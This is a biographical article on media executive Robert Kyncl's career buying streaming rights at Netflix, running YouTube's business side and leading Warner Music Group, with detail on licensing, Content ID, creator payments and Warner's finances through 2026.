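# Robert Kyncl: from Netflix and YouTube to Warner Music Group

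## Early career and the move from DVDs to streaming at Netflix

Robert Kyncl is a Czech-born American media executive. Since January 2023 he has been chief executive of Warner Music Group (WMG), one of the three largest record companies. Before that he bought film and television rights for Netflix and then ran the business side of YouTube. He appears in debates about generative AI, which produces new text, sound or images after training on large amounts of existing material. Record companies are affected because they own much of the music that developers might want for training, and because the technology can imitate their singers. In *Written Remarks for the Record*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Kyncl (2024) argued that everyone should have the right to decide how others use their name, likeness and voice, and that AI developers should license the copyrighted works they train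 on.

Kyncl has spent most of his career obtaining or granting licences. A licence is permission from a rights holder to use a work or a person's identity, usually for payment. Its terms may set how long the permission lasts, which service may use the work, and whether competitors can license it too. The rights holder still owns the work.

Recorded music normally involves two copyrights. The songwriter or a music publisher owns the composition (melody and words), and a record company usually owns the recording. A film director who wants Aretha Franklin's "Respect" on a soundtrack needs permission for both, while a band that records its own version uses only Otis Redding's composition. Warner is both a music publisher and a record company. Neither copyright covers the sound of a singer's voice itself, so a person who makes a new song in an imitation of Franklin's voice may not infringe either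 one.

### From Czechoslovakia to Netflix

Kyncl grew up in communist Czechoslovakia. He was born in 1970 and was the "black sheep" of his family because he did not go into medicine, according to Music Business Worldwide's career profile, *Robert Kyncl*. He told the Senate that he crossed the Atlantic in 1992 to attend a state university in New York. He took a degree in international relations at the State University of New York at New Paltz, according to the biography in the Paley Center's *Paley Dialogue*, and earned an MBA at Pepperdine University in California in 1997. In Pepperdine Magazine's interview *Across the YouNiverse* (2017), he said he came from "a country that didn't believe in the freedom of information" and found it amazing that YouTube could provide it.

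Kyncl's first job was in the mailroom of the talent agency J. Michael Bloom, a traditional way into Hollywood. He then worked briefly at HBO, the American pay-TV channel, and at ALFY, a children's entertainment start-up. TVRev's *The New Storytellers* omits both and lists a job at the film distributor Mutual Film Co. He may well have worked at all three, but the evidence for HBO and ALFY is stronger, because Kyncl recalled working at HBO and at "a kids' subscription service" in a 2021 interview quoted by Music Business Worldwide. TVRev also misdates his move to YouTube, giving 2011 instead of 2010.

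Kyncl joined Netflix in 2003. Music Business Worldwide says the company had "just 1,000 subscribers" when he arrived, which is about a thousand times too low. Netflix (2003) announced 1,052,000 subscribers at the end of March that year, and Netflix's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2004) gives 857,000 for the end of 2002 and 1,487,000 for the end of 2003. The annual report prints these figures in thousands, which may explain the error. Netflix had been on the stock market since May 2002, and in 2003 it made a profit after four straight years of losses.

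### Why streaming needed permission

In 2003, Netflix rented DVDs by mail. For $19.95 a month, a subscriber could keep three DVDs at a time, with no due dates, and received another by first-class mail after returning one. The company had more than 18,000 titles on more than 12 million discs.

Netflix did not need a licence to rent out DVDs. Under the first sale doctrine in US copyright law, a copyright owner who sells a copy of a work loses control over that copy, so the buyer may resell, lend or rent it. As CITP Blog's *The Decline of DVD-by-Mail* explains, Netflix in its early days bought discs from whatever retailers had them, and the studios could not object. It later signed contracts with studios, partly to get a more reliable supply, although copyright law did not directly require it to. Under these contracts, Netflix typically paid little up front for a disc and handed over a share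 of subscription revenue for a set period.

Streaming works differently because neither Netflix nor the viewer buys a copy. Netflix transmits the film, which can fall under a separate right of public performance that the first sale doctrine does not cover. A CITP Blog post noted that courts had not fully settled when a stream to one home counts as "public", but said that Netflix very probably needed permission for every film. Netflix's *Annual Report for the fiscal year ended December 31, 2009* told investors that the company was "completely dependent" on studios and distributors for streaming licences. They could refuse, change their terms, or in many cases withdraw a film at short notice, as happened with some titles in December 2008.

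The move to streaming changed the job of a film buyer at Netflix. If a studio was unhelpful about DVDs, the buyer could get them from a shop, but streaming a film required the internet rights. The buyer had to find out which company controlled those rights at each point in the film's life and persuade it to license them.

About a year after a big Hollywood film opened in cinemas, a pay-TV channel such as HBO, Showtime or Starz usually got it for about 18 months, as Bend Bulletin's *Netflix to pay nearly $1B for movie streaming rights* (2010) describes. More recently, the channels had also taken the web rights for that period. HBO's contract for Warner Bros. films, for example, excluded every other subscription service. When Netflix began streaming in 2007, it therefore had to make do with what was left, mostly films "you've never heard of", in the words of Ted Sarandos, its chief content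 officer.

### The Starz and Epix deals

In October 2008 Netflix got around the studios' existing contracts with pay-TV channels by licensing films from one of those channels, Starz. The three-year deal gave Netflix about 2,500 films, shows and concerts. It covered only two major studios, Disney and Sony, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More mainstream movies for Netflix online* (2008). The article also quoted an analyst who said Netflix needed the deal because critics of its streaming service complained of "cruddy content". Netflix paid $20 million to $30 million a year, Next TV's *Starz Pulls Plug on Netflix Deal* later reported. In return it got new films at the same time as the Starz channel, plus a live feed of the channel.

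Starz's chief executive, Bob Clasen, explained in VideoNuze's *Inside the Netflix-Starz Play Licensing Deal* why Starz agreed to the deal. Only about 17 million of more than 100 million American homes subscribed to Starz, so he saw room to grow online. He also regarded Netflix as one more distributor, with too small an online audience to threaten the cable companies that provided most of Starz's revenue. VideoNuze guessed at the time that Netflix was paying a high price, but within two years the price looked low.

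It is unclear whether Kyncl had any part in this deal. Neither VideoNuze nor Next TV names him, and Sarandos spoke for Netflix in World Screen's *Netflix, Starz in Streaming Deal*. Kyncl worked on buying content, so he could easily have been involved, but this is an inference.

The Epix deal is better documented, including Kyncl's part in it. Epix was a pay-TV channel that Paramount, Lionsgate and MGM had set up in 2008 to show their own films. It was losing money, and neither Comcast nor DirecTV carried it. On 10 August 2010 it announced that Netflix would stream its films from 1 September. The two companies did not disclose the terms, but the trade press reported a five-year contract worth close to $1 billion, and Wall Street analysts put it at about $900 million. The analysts' figure works out to about $180 million a year, six to nine times what Netflix paid Starz.

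Netflix also got less favourable timing for its money. A new film went first to Epix's own channel and on-demand service, and Netflix could stream it only 90 days later. Netflix then had it for up to 17 months before it moved to basic cable, according to Multichannel News' *Epix Punches Netflix Ticket Deal*. Epix wanted the delay because the cable and satellite companies that did carry it would have had little reason to keep paying for a channel whose films were on Netflix the same day. Lionsgate's chief executive, Jon Feltheimer, told analysts that the delay was "very important to us", as Cablefax reported. The delay was tolerable for Netflix. An analyst in Light Reading's *Netflix-EPIX Deal Puts Pressure on Cable* pointed out that many viewers have no idea when a film is supposed to reach which outlet. Before the deal, pay-TV channels had typically tied up such films for as long as nine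 years after their cinema release, according to the press release in Engadget's *Netflix, EPIX deal is official* (2010).

Accounts differ on how many films Netflix received. Pham put it at about 3,000 in *Netflix executive Robert Kyncl joins Google*, a Los Angeles Times post from September 2010. Multichannel News reported about 1,000 older titles at the start, with new releases to follow, and Light Reading quoted Epix's president, Mark Greenberg, as saying "several hundred". The larger number probably comes from Epix's separate statement that it would offer subscribers more than 3,000 films that year. About 1,000 is the safer figure for the opening catalogue.

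Netflix was spending about $600 million on postage in 2010, and Sarandos said he wanted to start paying that "huge pile of money" to studios and networks instead. Postage rose with every disc a subscriber ordered, while a streaming licence generally cost Netflix a fixed fee for its term, however many people watched. A large licence therefore became more attractive as more customers streamed.

Unlike the DVDs Netflix had bought, streaming films could disappear from its library if a licence was not renewed. Starz broke off renewal talks in 2011, and its films left Netflix at the end of February 2012. By then Netflix had more than 20 million streaming subscribers and was no longer the negligible distributor that Clasen had described. Its growth had reportedly triggered a clause in Starz's own contract with Sony that raised the price of Sony's films. When the Epix licence ended in 2015, Netflix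 lost *The Hunger Games* and *Transformers* (Ingram, 2015).

### How much of this was Kyncl's work

The firmest evidence of Kyncl's role at Netflix dates from September 2010, when he left for YouTube. A Netflix spokesman, Steve Swasey, told Pham that Kyncl "was a key person in our content acquisition team". Pham gave Kyncl's title as vice president of digital content acquisition, wrote that he had helped Netflix negotiate the Epix deal, and called him one of the "key architects" of the streaming service. Another post that month, the Los Angeles Times' *YouTube, Google dials up premium content, ogles studios with new management team* (2010), reported that he was "credited" with helping the service grow but did not identify who credited him.

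YouTube described his role more strongly. In *New additions to the YouTube team*, Salar Kamangar, then co-head of YouTube, credited Kyncl with "spearheading" Netflix's acquisition strategy for streaming and called him "instrumental" in its change from DVDs. Kamangar was announcing a hire, so he had reason to praise him. The Paley Center biography, which dates from Kyncl's YouTube years, also says he spearheaded the buying. By 2017 TVRev was writing that he had managed Netflix's whole transition to streaming.

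That last version overstates Kyncl's role. The evidence supports only that he was a senior member of the team that bought streaming rights and that he helped to negotiate its largest known contract up to that point. Sarandos was the chief content officer, and he spoke publicly for Netflix on both the Starz and the Epix deals. He also had a longer record with the studios. According to the Paley Center's *Roundtable Breakfast*, he had negotiated the industry's first DVD revenue-sharing agreement before he left the video retailer Video City in March 2000. Online delivery also did not begin as one buyer's project. In its annual report for 2003, the year Kyncl arrived, Netflix already said that it was working on film downloads and meant to offer subscribers a choice between those and discs.

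Kyncl told the Senate that he had spent eight years at Netflix, but he was there for about seven, from 2003 to September 2010. Even if he started on January 1, he left a few months short of eight years. He was probably counting calendar years.

Kyncl also left well before Netflix had completed the move from DVDs to streaming. In the last quarter of 2009, about 48% of subscribers streamed more than 15 minutes of video, while the company was still mailing about 2 million discs a day. Netflix told investors at the time that it expected most subscribers to keep watching mainly DVDs for the foreseeable future.

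## YouTube: paying creators, policing copyright and selling subscriptions

Kyncl joined YouTube in September 2010 as global head of TV and film entertainment. Google had bought the site for $1.65 billion in 2006. Kyncl's job was to deal with film studios, broadcasters, cable networks and talent agencies. When Kamangar announced the hire, he noted that Chris Maxcy would continue to handle music.

At first Kyncl did much the same work at YouTube as he had at Netflix. He helped secure films from the major studios for YouTube's new rental service, according to Helft's Fortune feature *How YouTube changes everything* (2013). But YouTube's main business did not depend on such licences, because its users uploaded videos without waiting for a contract. Kyncl described the difference in a New Yorker article excerpted in Longreads' *Google and YouTube exec Robert Kyncl's plans for the future* (2012).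 He said Silicon Valley relied on abundance, while entertainment worked by "withholding content with the purpose of increasing its value". Epix's 90-day delay was an example of such withholding.

By October 2011 he was global head of content partnerships, according to Tubefilter's *My Damn Channel Tapped for YouTube Original Channels* (2011), and in July 2013 Helft called him "head of content and business operations". When he took his last post, chief business officer, is less clear. One copy of a blog post by Kyncl (2012), *YouTube's original channels go global*, already lists him under that title, but another copy, from YouTube (2012), has "VP, Global Head of Content". The first was probably updated later. He was certainly chief business officer by December 2016. In March 2018 The Hollywood Reporter wrote that he ran all of YouTube's business side, including relations with advertisers and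 creators, and had close to 1,000 staff in 32 countries.

### A hundred channels of original programming

On 28 October 2011 Kyncl announced that YouTube would help pay for about 100 new channels, from producers including Madonna, the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal and the skateboarder Tony Hawk. YouTube reportedly set aside $100 million for them. Tubefilter's *YouTube Reveals Original Channels* (2011) reported that YouTube would pay up to $5 million per channel and that the channels would together produce about 25 hours of new programming a day.

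The payments were advances on the channels' future share of advertising revenue. A producer who took $1 million would normally receive nothing more until the channel's share had covered that sum. If it never did, YouTube bore the loss. YouTube took the risk because advertisers paid much more to reach people through television, and it hoped that professional programmes would narrow the gap. It also redesigned the site around channels to encourage producers to make regular series instead of hoping for one viral hit.

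A year later Kyncl reported that the top 25 channels were averaging more than a million views a week, a figure that excludes the other three-quarters of the channels. The following month The Next Web's *YouTube prepares its second Channels push* (2012), citing Ad Age, reported that only 30 to 40 percent of the channels would get more money. The Day, which quoted Kyncl as saying "we're 300 percent smarter than we were in January", reported that the others could continue at their own expense.

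Most of the channels had disappeared by the time *End of Original Content*, on a University of Southern California website, looked back at the programme. It put the cost at more than $300 million including marketing. The total is uncertain, because Helft cites a reported $200 million in funding and YouTube executives disputed even the original $100 million. *End of Original Content* also quotes Tubefilter as saying that creators who had started on YouTube were far more likely to build successful channels than stars from traditional media.

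One exception was AwesomenessTV, a channel for teenagers that Brian Robbins, an established Hollywood producer, started with YouTube's money. It gained more than 675,000 subscribers in under a year, and DreamWorks Animation bought it for $33 million. But Robbins had designed it for YouTube's audience and had already made a film about a YouTube character.

YouTube began supporting its own creators before the celebrity channels appeared. In May 2011 it chose 25 of them for training and gave each $35,000, as Walker describes in *On YouTube, amateur is the new pro*. That came to $875,000, less than 1 percent of the original-channels budget. Established YouTubers' production companies made about a third of the funded channels. One, Philip DeFranco's SourceFed, had 100 million views in its first five months. YouTube later opened a 41,000-square-foot studio for creators in Los Angeles and ran a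 three-month course there.

### How creators are paid

Most creators never received an advance. Instead, YouTube typically gives them 55 percent of the revenue from advertising on their videos and keeps the rest. Unlike Netflix, which pays fixed licence fees, YouTube owes a creator nothing for a video that attracts no advertising, even though the creator has already paid to make it.

Kyncl compared television to wholesale, in which a producer sells a programme to a network, and YouTube to retail. A creator on YouTube does not need a network's approval but has to find the viewers. Walker estimated that Bryan Odell, a 21-year-old from Nebraska who interviewed rock bands, could make more than $4,000 a month from about two million monthly views. Another creator, Meghan Camarena, probably made $1,000 to $2,000 a month from advertising and earned most of her income from side deals. These figures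 are rough because YouTube did not allow creators to disclose their advertising income.

The entrepreneur Jason Calacanis took money from Kyncl's programme and then left it, calling YouTube "a trap" for businesses. He objected to YouTube's 45 percent share, its lack of marketing help and its control over the relationship with viewers. Robbins also thought the share was too high and hoped for about 30 percent. YouTube said the share reflected the high cost of streaming video around the world. That cost is real, but Barclays estimated at the time that YouTube had an operating margin of 30 to 35 percent, so it could probably have afforded to take less.

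Near the end of his time at YouTube, Kyncl said the company had two million paid partners and had paid out $30 billion in three years, according to the Royal Television Society's *YouTube's chief business officer tells the RTS*. That averages about $5,000 per partner a year, but it is a poor guide to what ordinary creators earned because the total includes payments to record companies and other media businesses.

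### What happens to a home video with a Warner song in it

Suppose a parent films a birthday party while a Warner recording plays in the background, then uploads the video to YouTube without a licence for the song. YouTube handles most such cases with Content ID, its system for finding copyrighted material in uploads.

1. **Reference file.** Warner has already given YouTube a copy of the recording, along with details of what it owns. The composition has its own entry.
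2. **Fingerprint.** Software turns the recording into what eWEEK described in 2007 as a "fingerprint", a distinctive digital signature. Comparing whole files would not work here, since the home video is a different file and people are talking over the music.
3. **Match.** YouTube scans the parent's video on upload and compares it with the references. If it finds the song, it places a claim on the video for Warner.
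4. **The owner's choice.** Warner has told YouTube in advance what to do with matches. It can block the video, track its audience or earn money from it, and it can choose differently for each country, as YouTube's *How Content ID works* explains. If Warner wants to earn from the recording but the composition's owner wants to block it, YouTube applies the stricter instruction, according to YouTube's *Content ID for music partners*.
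5. **Payment.** If the owners choose to earn money, YouTube runs advertisements on the video and pays them a share. The parent usually gets nothing, although YouTube sometimes gives the uploader a part.

Content ID can detect a match, but it cannot tell whether the uploader had permission or a legal exception. Van der Sar (2026) reports in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* that few uploaders dispute claims, but those who do win more often than not. This shows that some claims are wrong, though people with good cases are also the most likely to dispute them. YouTube gives access to Content ID only to copyright owners with a substantial body of original material that users frequently upload, so a musician with a few songs may not qualify.

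YouTube was testing this system three years before Kyncl arrived. In September 2006 Warner Music Group (2006) announced a deal to share advertising revenue from users' videos containing its music, and YouTube promised to have an identification system by the end of that year. *Can Google's Video ID System Secure YouTube?* (Needle, 2007) reported that YouTube released a test version in October 2007, while the media company Viacom was suing it for more than $1 billion over unauthorised uploads.

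Kyncl helped run the business while Content ID payments grew, and he cited the system as evidence that YouTube treated copyright owners well. Payments had reached $2 billion by July 2016, according to Tubefilter (2016), and more than $9 billion by December 2022, just before he moved to Warner, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. He later offered Content ID as a model for dealing with AI. However, the system he knew looked for copies of works, and YouTube did not announce that it was detecting AI-simulated singing voices until December 2026, in Diab's *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026).

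### Safe harbour and the price of music

YouTube could host the birthday video because of safe harbour, a rule in the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It shields a platform from liability for users' uploads if the platform meets certain conditions, such as removing infringing material when the copyright owner reports it. According to Fortune (2016), the artist manager Irving Azoff complained that YouTube "hides behind" this rule and pays musicians a "pittance".

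The record companies argued that they had less bargaining power with YouTube than with other streaming services. If Warner refuses to license an ordinary streaming service, the service has to do without Warner's music, but if it refuses YouTube, users go on uploading the songs and Warner has to keep finding and reporting them. Steve Cooper, Kyncl's predecessor as Warner's chief executive, told staff in 2017 that this ruled out any "willing buyer, willing seller" negotiation. He had just renewed Warner's licence with YouTube on what he called the best possible terms "under very difficult circumstances".

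Warner had already tried refusing YouTube's terms, withdrawing its music in late 2008 but returning about nine months later. In the year after the withdrawal, it spent $2 million on "largely unsuccessful" attempts to keep its music off the site, then accepted a deal scarcely better than the one it had rejected, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner and YouTube sign new deal… 'under very difficult circumstances'*. These details come from Warner's filing with the US Copyright Office, and Warner wanted the law changed. Even so, they are better evidence than the industry's complaints about low payments, because they show what happened when a large company withdrew its music.

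YouTube responded that it paid a great deal and was bringing in new money. In December 2016, Kyncl wrote in *A billion reasons to celebrate music on YouTube* that it had paid the music industry more than $1 billion from advertising in 12 months. He argued that advertising and subscriptions were "two strong engines of growth", and that music could come to earn roughly equal amounts from each, as television did. IFPI, the record companies' international trade body, replied that this was just over $1 for each of YouTube's 800 million music users for the year, according to VCPost's *YouTube's $1B Royalties Still Not Enough* (2016).

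IFPI's later figures for 2016 made the gap look wider. Video services such as YouTube had paid $553 million for an audience of more than 900 million, or about 61 cents each. Audio streaming services had paid $3.9 billion for 212 million users, or about $18 each. The $553 million went only to owners of recordings, whereas Kyncl's total was for the whole music industry, which may explain much of the difference. The comparison with audio services is also uneven because many of their users pay a monthly fee. Hypebot put Spotify's paying subscribers at about 40 million out of 100 to 120 million users.

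The record companies feared that free music on YouTube kept people from subscribing elsewhere. Google disagreed, citing RBB Economics research in four European countries which found that YouTube expanded the market (Recording Academy, 2017). YouTube's head of music, Lyor Cohen, also disputed Cooper's account of the negotiations, saying that safe harbour had not come up (Cooke, 2017, *No safe harbour talk in Warner negotiations, says YouTube's Lyor Cohen*). That hardly answers Cooper, because both sides knew what would happen without a deal, whether or not anyone mentioned it.

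Kyncl argued about copyright law most openly in 2018, when the European Union was considering a rule, then called Article 13, that would make platforms legally responsible for infringing uploads. In YouTube's *Why creators should care about European copyright rules* (2018), he warned that the rule could discourage or even prohibit platforms from hosting users' videos. He also wrote that copyright owners using YouTube's tools left the videos up in over 90 percent of cases. But owners who can either block a video or earn a little from it may well take the money and still think the rate unfair.

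Music industry representatives called the threat to users' videos "bogus", according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube slams article 13 as it weighs in on European Copyright Directive*. Kyncl (2018) returned to the subject that December in the Independent with *As someone who grew up under an oppressive regime*. He recalled bending a radio antenna to hear Radio Free Europe and said that lawmakers were overlooking creators. In the previous 90 days, he said, 185,000 of their channels in the EU had earned money. The EU adopted the directive in 2019, renumbering the rule as Article 17. YouTube still hosts users' videos in Europe, so the worst outcome he described did not happen, although the final text also differed from the draft he had attacked.

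### Selling subscriptions

YouTube Red, which launched in the United States in October 2015, was YouTube's main attempt to add subscription revenue to its advertising revenue. Subscribers could watch all of YouTube without advertisements, save videos to watch offline and see original programmes. It started slowly. Hypebot cited an estimate of 1.2 to 1.5 million subscribers in late 2016, including those of Google Play Music. When The Hollywood Reporter asked in 2018 how many subscribers Red had, Kyncl joked "Two billion" and declined to give the number.

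Kyncl wanted YouTube to make 20 to 30 original projects a year, far fewer than the 700 Netflix planned for 2018, because subscribers were mainly paying for a better version of a site that already had plenty to watch. In 2018 YouTube renamed Red as YouTube Premium and introduced a new paid music service, YouTube Music. It later made its original programmes free to watch with advertisements. YouTube TV, launched in 2017, is a separate service that offers a package of live television channels over the internet as an alternative to cable.

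In November 2022, shortly before Kyncl left, YouTube reported 80 million Premium and Music subscribers. The figure included people on free trials, though news reports often describe all of them as paying. By January 2024 the total, again including trials, was more than 100 million. Advertising still brings in most of YouTube's revenue, accounting for $40.4 billion of more than $60 billion in 2025, according to Advanced Television's *YouTube worth $40bn to advertisers but growth decelerating* (2026).

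### *Streampunks*

Kyncl set out his view of YouTube in *Streampunks*, a book he wrote with the Google speechwriter Maany Peyvan and published in September 2017. It argues that online video has produced a new kind of entertainer, who builds an audience without a television network, and new kinds of programme that networks would not have made. It also rejects the worry that technology is impoverishing artists or lowering quality, according to Smithsonian Associates' *How YouTube Remade Media* (2017).

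One chapter is about Jenny Doan, who teaches quilting on the Missouri Star Quilt Company's channel. Viewers who learn a pattern from her may buy fabric from the company. Kyncl told Pepperdine Magazine that she had used YouTube to create demand for her product and had "completely revitalized" Hamilton, Missouri. He also cited her as evidence that YouTube was "not just for 20-year-old whiz kids".

Doan's story shows that a free video can support a substantial business, but it is weaker evidence that YouTube pays creators well, because selling quilting supplies can bring in money that advertising does not. Musicians may have less to sell. The critic Jacob Silverman, quoted in Truthdig's *'Knocking Off YouTube's Populist Halo'*, accepted that musicians should look for income from merchandise and concerts, but said this did not make up for how little streaming paid for their music. He was writing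 about streaming in general, not about *Streampunks*.

Trade press coverage of the book was friendly and relied heavily on Kyncl himself. In the Tubefilter column *Insights*, Bloom suggested that Kyncl had had a "near-perfect view" of how the internet changed entertainment. He did see a great deal from inside, but he was also responsible for YouTube's revenue and its relations with the creators he was praising. The book is therefore a good guide to how he understood the business, but not to how the average creator fared.

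### Logan Paul and the Neistat interview

Around the start of 2018, Logan Paul, one of YouTube's biggest stars, posted a video from Japan's Aokigahara forest that showed the body of a man who appeared to have killed himself. The video became a top trending video. YouTube took ten days to announce a punishment, according to Tubefilter (2018). It removed Paul from Google Preferred, the group of popular channels it sold to advertisers at a premium, and put its original projects with him on hold. It suspended advertising on his channel in February, after further misconduct.

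Kyncl told the BBC that YouTube should not be regulated like television because "we're a platform that distributes the content" (*After Logan Paul scandal, YouTube says it shouldn't be regulated like TV*). This was true of most uploads, which YouTube does not commission, but it was less convincing for Logan Paul, who had been working with YouTube on original projects. In the same interview, Kyncl defended a new rule that channels needed 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year to carry advertisements. The rule made it harder for someone to start earning again right after YouTube had shut down their abusive channel, but it did nothing about stars like Paul, who easily met both conditions.

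In February Kyncl answered questions from Casey Neistat, a popular creator who had criticised YouTube's response. He called the interview "risky", according to Tubefilter's *Casey Neistat Interviews YouTube Exec Robert Kyncl About Drama Culture, Female Creators* (2018). Neistat asked how Paul's video had reached the homepage. Kyncl replied that there were no simple answers, except that many people had searched for it, and Neistat moved on without asking whether any employee had checked the trending list. Neistat ended by recommending *Streampunks*, a book in which he appears, according to the publisher's description. What's Trending's *Casey Neistat Gets to the Heart of YouTube Corporate with Robert Kyncl* called the conversation "revealing", but Gizmodo Australia dismissed it as "warmed-over PR and a book plug".

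Gizmodo Australia's criticism seems fair, at least about that exchange. Kyncl was more direct in March, when he told The Hollywood Reporter "We should have done better" and said that YouTube had been "slow on our social response". But he was talking about how YouTube had communicated, and did not answer Neistat's question about the homepage.

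## Running Warner Music Group since 2023

Warner announced in September 2022 that Kyncl would succeed Steve Cooper, its chief executive since 2011. They shared the job in January 2023, and Kyncl took sole charge on 1 February. Len Blavatnik, whose investment company Access Industries controls Warner, said Kyncl's "command of technology to serve creativity" would create new opportunities for artists and songwriters, BroadcastPro ME reported. Warner earned about two-thirds of its recorded-music revenue from streaming, so its chief executive spent much of his time dealing with technology companies. Kyncl had worked at one for 12 years but had never run a record label.

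Access bought Warner in 2011 and sold some of its shares to the public in June 2020. It kept a separate class of shares that carries about 98 percent of the votes and 72 percent of the economic interest, according to Warner Music Group's *Form 10-K* for the year to September 2025. Other shareholders therefore cannot outvote Access, which in effect chooses the board that employs Kyncl.

### How a subscription becomes revenue for Warner

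Recorded music brought in $5.408 billion of Warner's revenue in the year to September 2025, or 81 percent, and publishing brought in $1.306 billion.

A new artist typically gives Warner ownership of the recordings, or a long exclusive licence, in return for royalties and an advance. Warner recovers the advance, and usually the recording costs, from the artist's royalties. Established artists get larger advances and higher royalty rates, and more often license their recordings to Warner than hand over ownership. In publishing, Warner collects money whenever someone streams, performs or records a song, or uses it in a film, and passes a percentage to the songwriter.

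Streaming contracts vary, but a simplified example with invented numbers shows how payments usually work. Suppose a service has a million subscribers paying $10 a month and owes half of its revenue to the owners of recordings. If Warner's recordings account for 20 percent of listening, Warner receives $1 million a month. If the service raises its price to $12 and nobody cancels, Warner receives $1.2 million.

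Discounts have the opposite effect. If family plans and free trials bring the average price down to $8, Warner's share falls to $800,000. Warner can protect itself with a per-subscriber minimum, a contract term that sets the least it will receive for each subscriber. With a minimum of $1, it would still get $1 million.

The service pays for the compositions separately. In the United States, the headline royalty rate in 2025 was 15.25 percent of the service's revenue, or about $1.5 million in this example for all publishers and songwriters together.

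### The case for higher prices

Kyncl has made "growing the value of music" one of Warner's three priorities, alongside market share and efficiency. In a November 2025 statement, reproduced in *WMG Announces It's Full-Year Financial Results*, he said this meant "volume and rate increases". In other words, Warner wants more subscribers and wants each of them to pay more.

The argument for raising prices is strongest in countries where most potential customers already subscribe. Warner has cited Goldman Sachs estimates that 67 percent of people in Sweden and 57 percent in the United States are paying subscribers, compared with 3 percent in India. New subscribers therefore increasingly come from countries where people can afford less. IFPI counted 752 million paid subscribers worldwide at the end of 2024, 10.6 percent more than a year earlier, while streaming revenue grew by only 7.3 percent.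 Subscriptions generated $15.2 billion for owners of recordings that year, or about $20 per subscriber.

Amazon raised its music prices in 2024, and Spotify and YouTube raised theirs in many countries in 2025. But Warner does not set these prices, and it told investors it had "limited ability" to raise what it charges the services. A service could also raise its price and try to keep more of the money.

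Warner has responded by negotiating higher per-subscriber minimums. The company said these increases and market share gains were the reason its streaming growth accelerated in January to March 2026 (Warner Music Group, 2026). Lou Dickler, the acting chief financial officer, told analysts that the benefit from higher subscription prices would fade in early 2027, once Spotify's latest increase was a year old (Boles, 2026, *YouTube paid Warner Music about $1bn in fiscal 2026*). Warner would then need another price rise or better terms to keep growing at the same rate.

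### Three rounds of job cuts

Kyncl announced his first job cuts on 29 March 2023, less than three months after he started. Warner would cut about 270 jobs, roughly 4 percent of its workforce. In a memo quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Warner to reduce global workforce by around 4%*, he told staff that many of the company's leaders had concluded that "we need to make some hard choices in order to evolve".

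Warner expected the job cuts to save $22 million by the end of that September and $50 million a year afterwards, and planned to reinvest the money, according to Radio X's *Warner Music Group Layoffs Are About Reinvesting in Itself* (2023). Music Week's *Warner Music to cut 270 jobs* reported that the cuts were meant to pay for technology and new skills, not to increase profit. Kyncl had already hired Ariel Bardin, a former YouTube executive, as Warner's first president of technology.

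In February 2024 Warner announced a second, larger round of cuts. It planned to eliminate about 600 jobs, or 10 percent of its staff, and leave businesses such as its music news websites. It aimed to save $200 million a year and said most of the savings would go back into music. That September it raised the totals to about 750 jobs and $260 million a year.

A third plan, in 2025, aimed to cut annual costs by $200 million in 2026 and $300 million in 2027, according to Quartr's *Warner Music Group (WMG) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. This time Warner told investors the savings should add 1.5 to 2 percentage points to its profit margin in the year to September 2026.

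Kyncl first justified the job cuts as a way to fund investment, but by 2025 Warner was also using them to raise profits. It had about 5,500 employees in September 2025, down from at least 6,000 before the first round of cuts, judging by the percentages it gave in 2023.

### Believe and the Bain venture

In early 2024 Kyncl considered buying Believe, a Paris company that distributes music for independent artists and labels. Believe's founder and two investment firms had offered €15 a share. Warner said in March that it might pay at least €17, but in April it decided not to make a formal offer.

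Believe would have brought Warner many artists who did not want a traditional record contract. But a distributor usually owns little of the music it handles, so its clients can leave. Warner had this problem with the music company BMG. The end of their distribution agreement reduced Warner's digital revenue by $10 million in April to June 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *WMG calendar Q2* (2026).

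Kyncl bought the rest of 10K Projects, a young label in which Warner had taken a stake in 2023. He also used another company's money to buy the rights to older music. In July 2025 Warner and the investment firm Bain Capital announced a joint venture to spend up to $1.2 billion on catalogues (collections of existing recordings or songs). They later raised the limit to $1.65 billion, according to Music In Africa's *Warner Music Group reports Q4 revenue growth as net income declines*. By the end of March 2026 the venture had bought $650 million worth of catalogues.

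Warner and Bain each own half of the venture, and Warner markets, distributes and administers the music the venture buys. The arrangement lets Warner, which already has substantial debt, bid for more music than it could otherwise afford. In exchange, Bain receives an agreed return on its investment before Warner earns anything on its own investment, so Warner's return falls first if a catalogue earns less than expected. Warner must also generally offer the venture the first chance to buy any catalogue that meets the venture's criteria, even one Warner would have preferred to own outright.

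### Changes at the top in 2026

Armin Zerza, Warner's finance chief and chief operating officer, left immediately on Friday 31 July 2026, citing personal reasons. He had joined from the games company Activision Blizzard only in May 2025. Dickler, the chief accounting officer, took over the finances temporarily, and Tom Corson of Warner Records became chief operating officer, according to Reuters' *Warner Music Group reshuffles leadership as CFO exits* (2026). Warner published preliminary quarterly results the following Monday and moved the full results forward to Wednesday. When a finance chief leaves suddenly, investors can suspect a problem in the accounts, which may be why Warner hurried. The results were good, with revenue up 9.3 percent after adjusting for exchange rates.

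In September Kyncl reorganised the company's regional and label management. Alejandro Duque, who had run the Latin American business, became head of Warner Music International, and Aaron Bay-Schuck took sole charge of Warner Records. Elliot Grainge, who co-founded 10K Projects and runs Atlantic, also became chairman of Warner's American distribution business for independent labels. Simon Robson, an executive with almost 30 years at Warner, is leaving in December. Kyncl said the promotions rewarded people who had transformed their parts of the business (Schwenger, 2026, *Warner Music Group beruft Val Blavatnik ins Management*).

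The same reorganisation gave a new post to Len Blavatnik's son Val, who already sat on the board and advised Kyncl. Val now oversees the company's investment strategy and its business strategy in North America and the UK. Kyncl welcomed his "operational and strategic focus". Len Blavatnik could already overrule Kyncl through Access's votes, and the family now also has a direct role in daily management. It is too early to know whether this will help Kyncl or limit his independence.

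### Record results, and how much Kyncl contributed

Warner's revenue rose 11 percent in the year to September 2026, from $6.707 billion to $7.437 billion. Net income nearly doubled, from $370 million to $735 million, according to Schlinger (2026) in *Warner Music verdoppelt Nettogewinne im Geschäftsjahr*. Lind (2026) reported in *The Biz* that July to September was Warner's first quarter with more than $2 billion in revenue.

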